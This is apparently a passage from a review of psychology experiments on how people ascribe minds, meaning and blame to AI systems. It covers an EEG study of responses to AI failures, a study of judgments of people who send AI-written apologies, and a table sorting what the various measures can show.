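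How a system's behavior is explained can also affect how people respond when it fails. In *Intentional or Designed?*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024) explained generative AI to people in terms of either a mind or its design, and used EEG to record their responses to its failures. The AI failed at emotional tasks, such as giving support, or mechanical tasks, such as finding information. When it failed at an emotional task, theta activity, a slow brain rhythm associated with processing conflicting information, was stronger after the explanation in terms of a mind. After the design explanation, theta activity was weaker for emotional failures than for mechanical ones.

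People who hear that an AI system has a mind may expect it to handle emotions well and find it more jarring when it doesn't. This would fit the results, but theta activity cannot show what people expected or whether they believed what they were told. A person could also expect emotional support from a program without thinking it felt anything.

People may also blame a human for using machine-written text. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology by email. They judged the sender more harshly when they knew that AI had written the message. They evidently understood the words as an apology, but they rated the person who sent it, not the system that wrote it.

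### What the experiments measure

The table sorts the main measures by what they can show. Some experiments appear more than once because they measured several things.

| Attribution or response | Measures |
|---|---|
| Meaning credited to words | Accepting what AI-labelled sentences state and presuppose; judging whether an AI companion's reply literally fits a remark; responding to contradictions in Theta's answers |
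| States credited to the system | Explaining a reply as irony or misunderstanding; deciding whether a virtual character is asking for a block; rating a model's knowledge, beliefs, intentions and feelings |
| Trust or blame only | Following advice that supposedly comes from ChatGPT; agreeing with Theta's answers overall; rating Dr. A.I.'s responsibility; judging someone who sends an AI-written apology |

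The EEG results do not fit neatly into any row because they show how strongly people responded to words and failures, but not what people ascribed to the machine.

The measures of meaning were based on how participants used a text, and did not require them to say whether its words referred to anything. Devitt and Porot recommend this approach for names. Its weakness here is that someone who only pretends that a competent speaker wrote the text would use it in the same way.

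The ratings of "knowing things" come closest to measuring whether people think a chatbot knows about a particular thing, but they concern a general capacity. Someone could give a language model the highest rating for knowledge and still say that it knew nothing about *The Ferry Accounts* until it opened the file.
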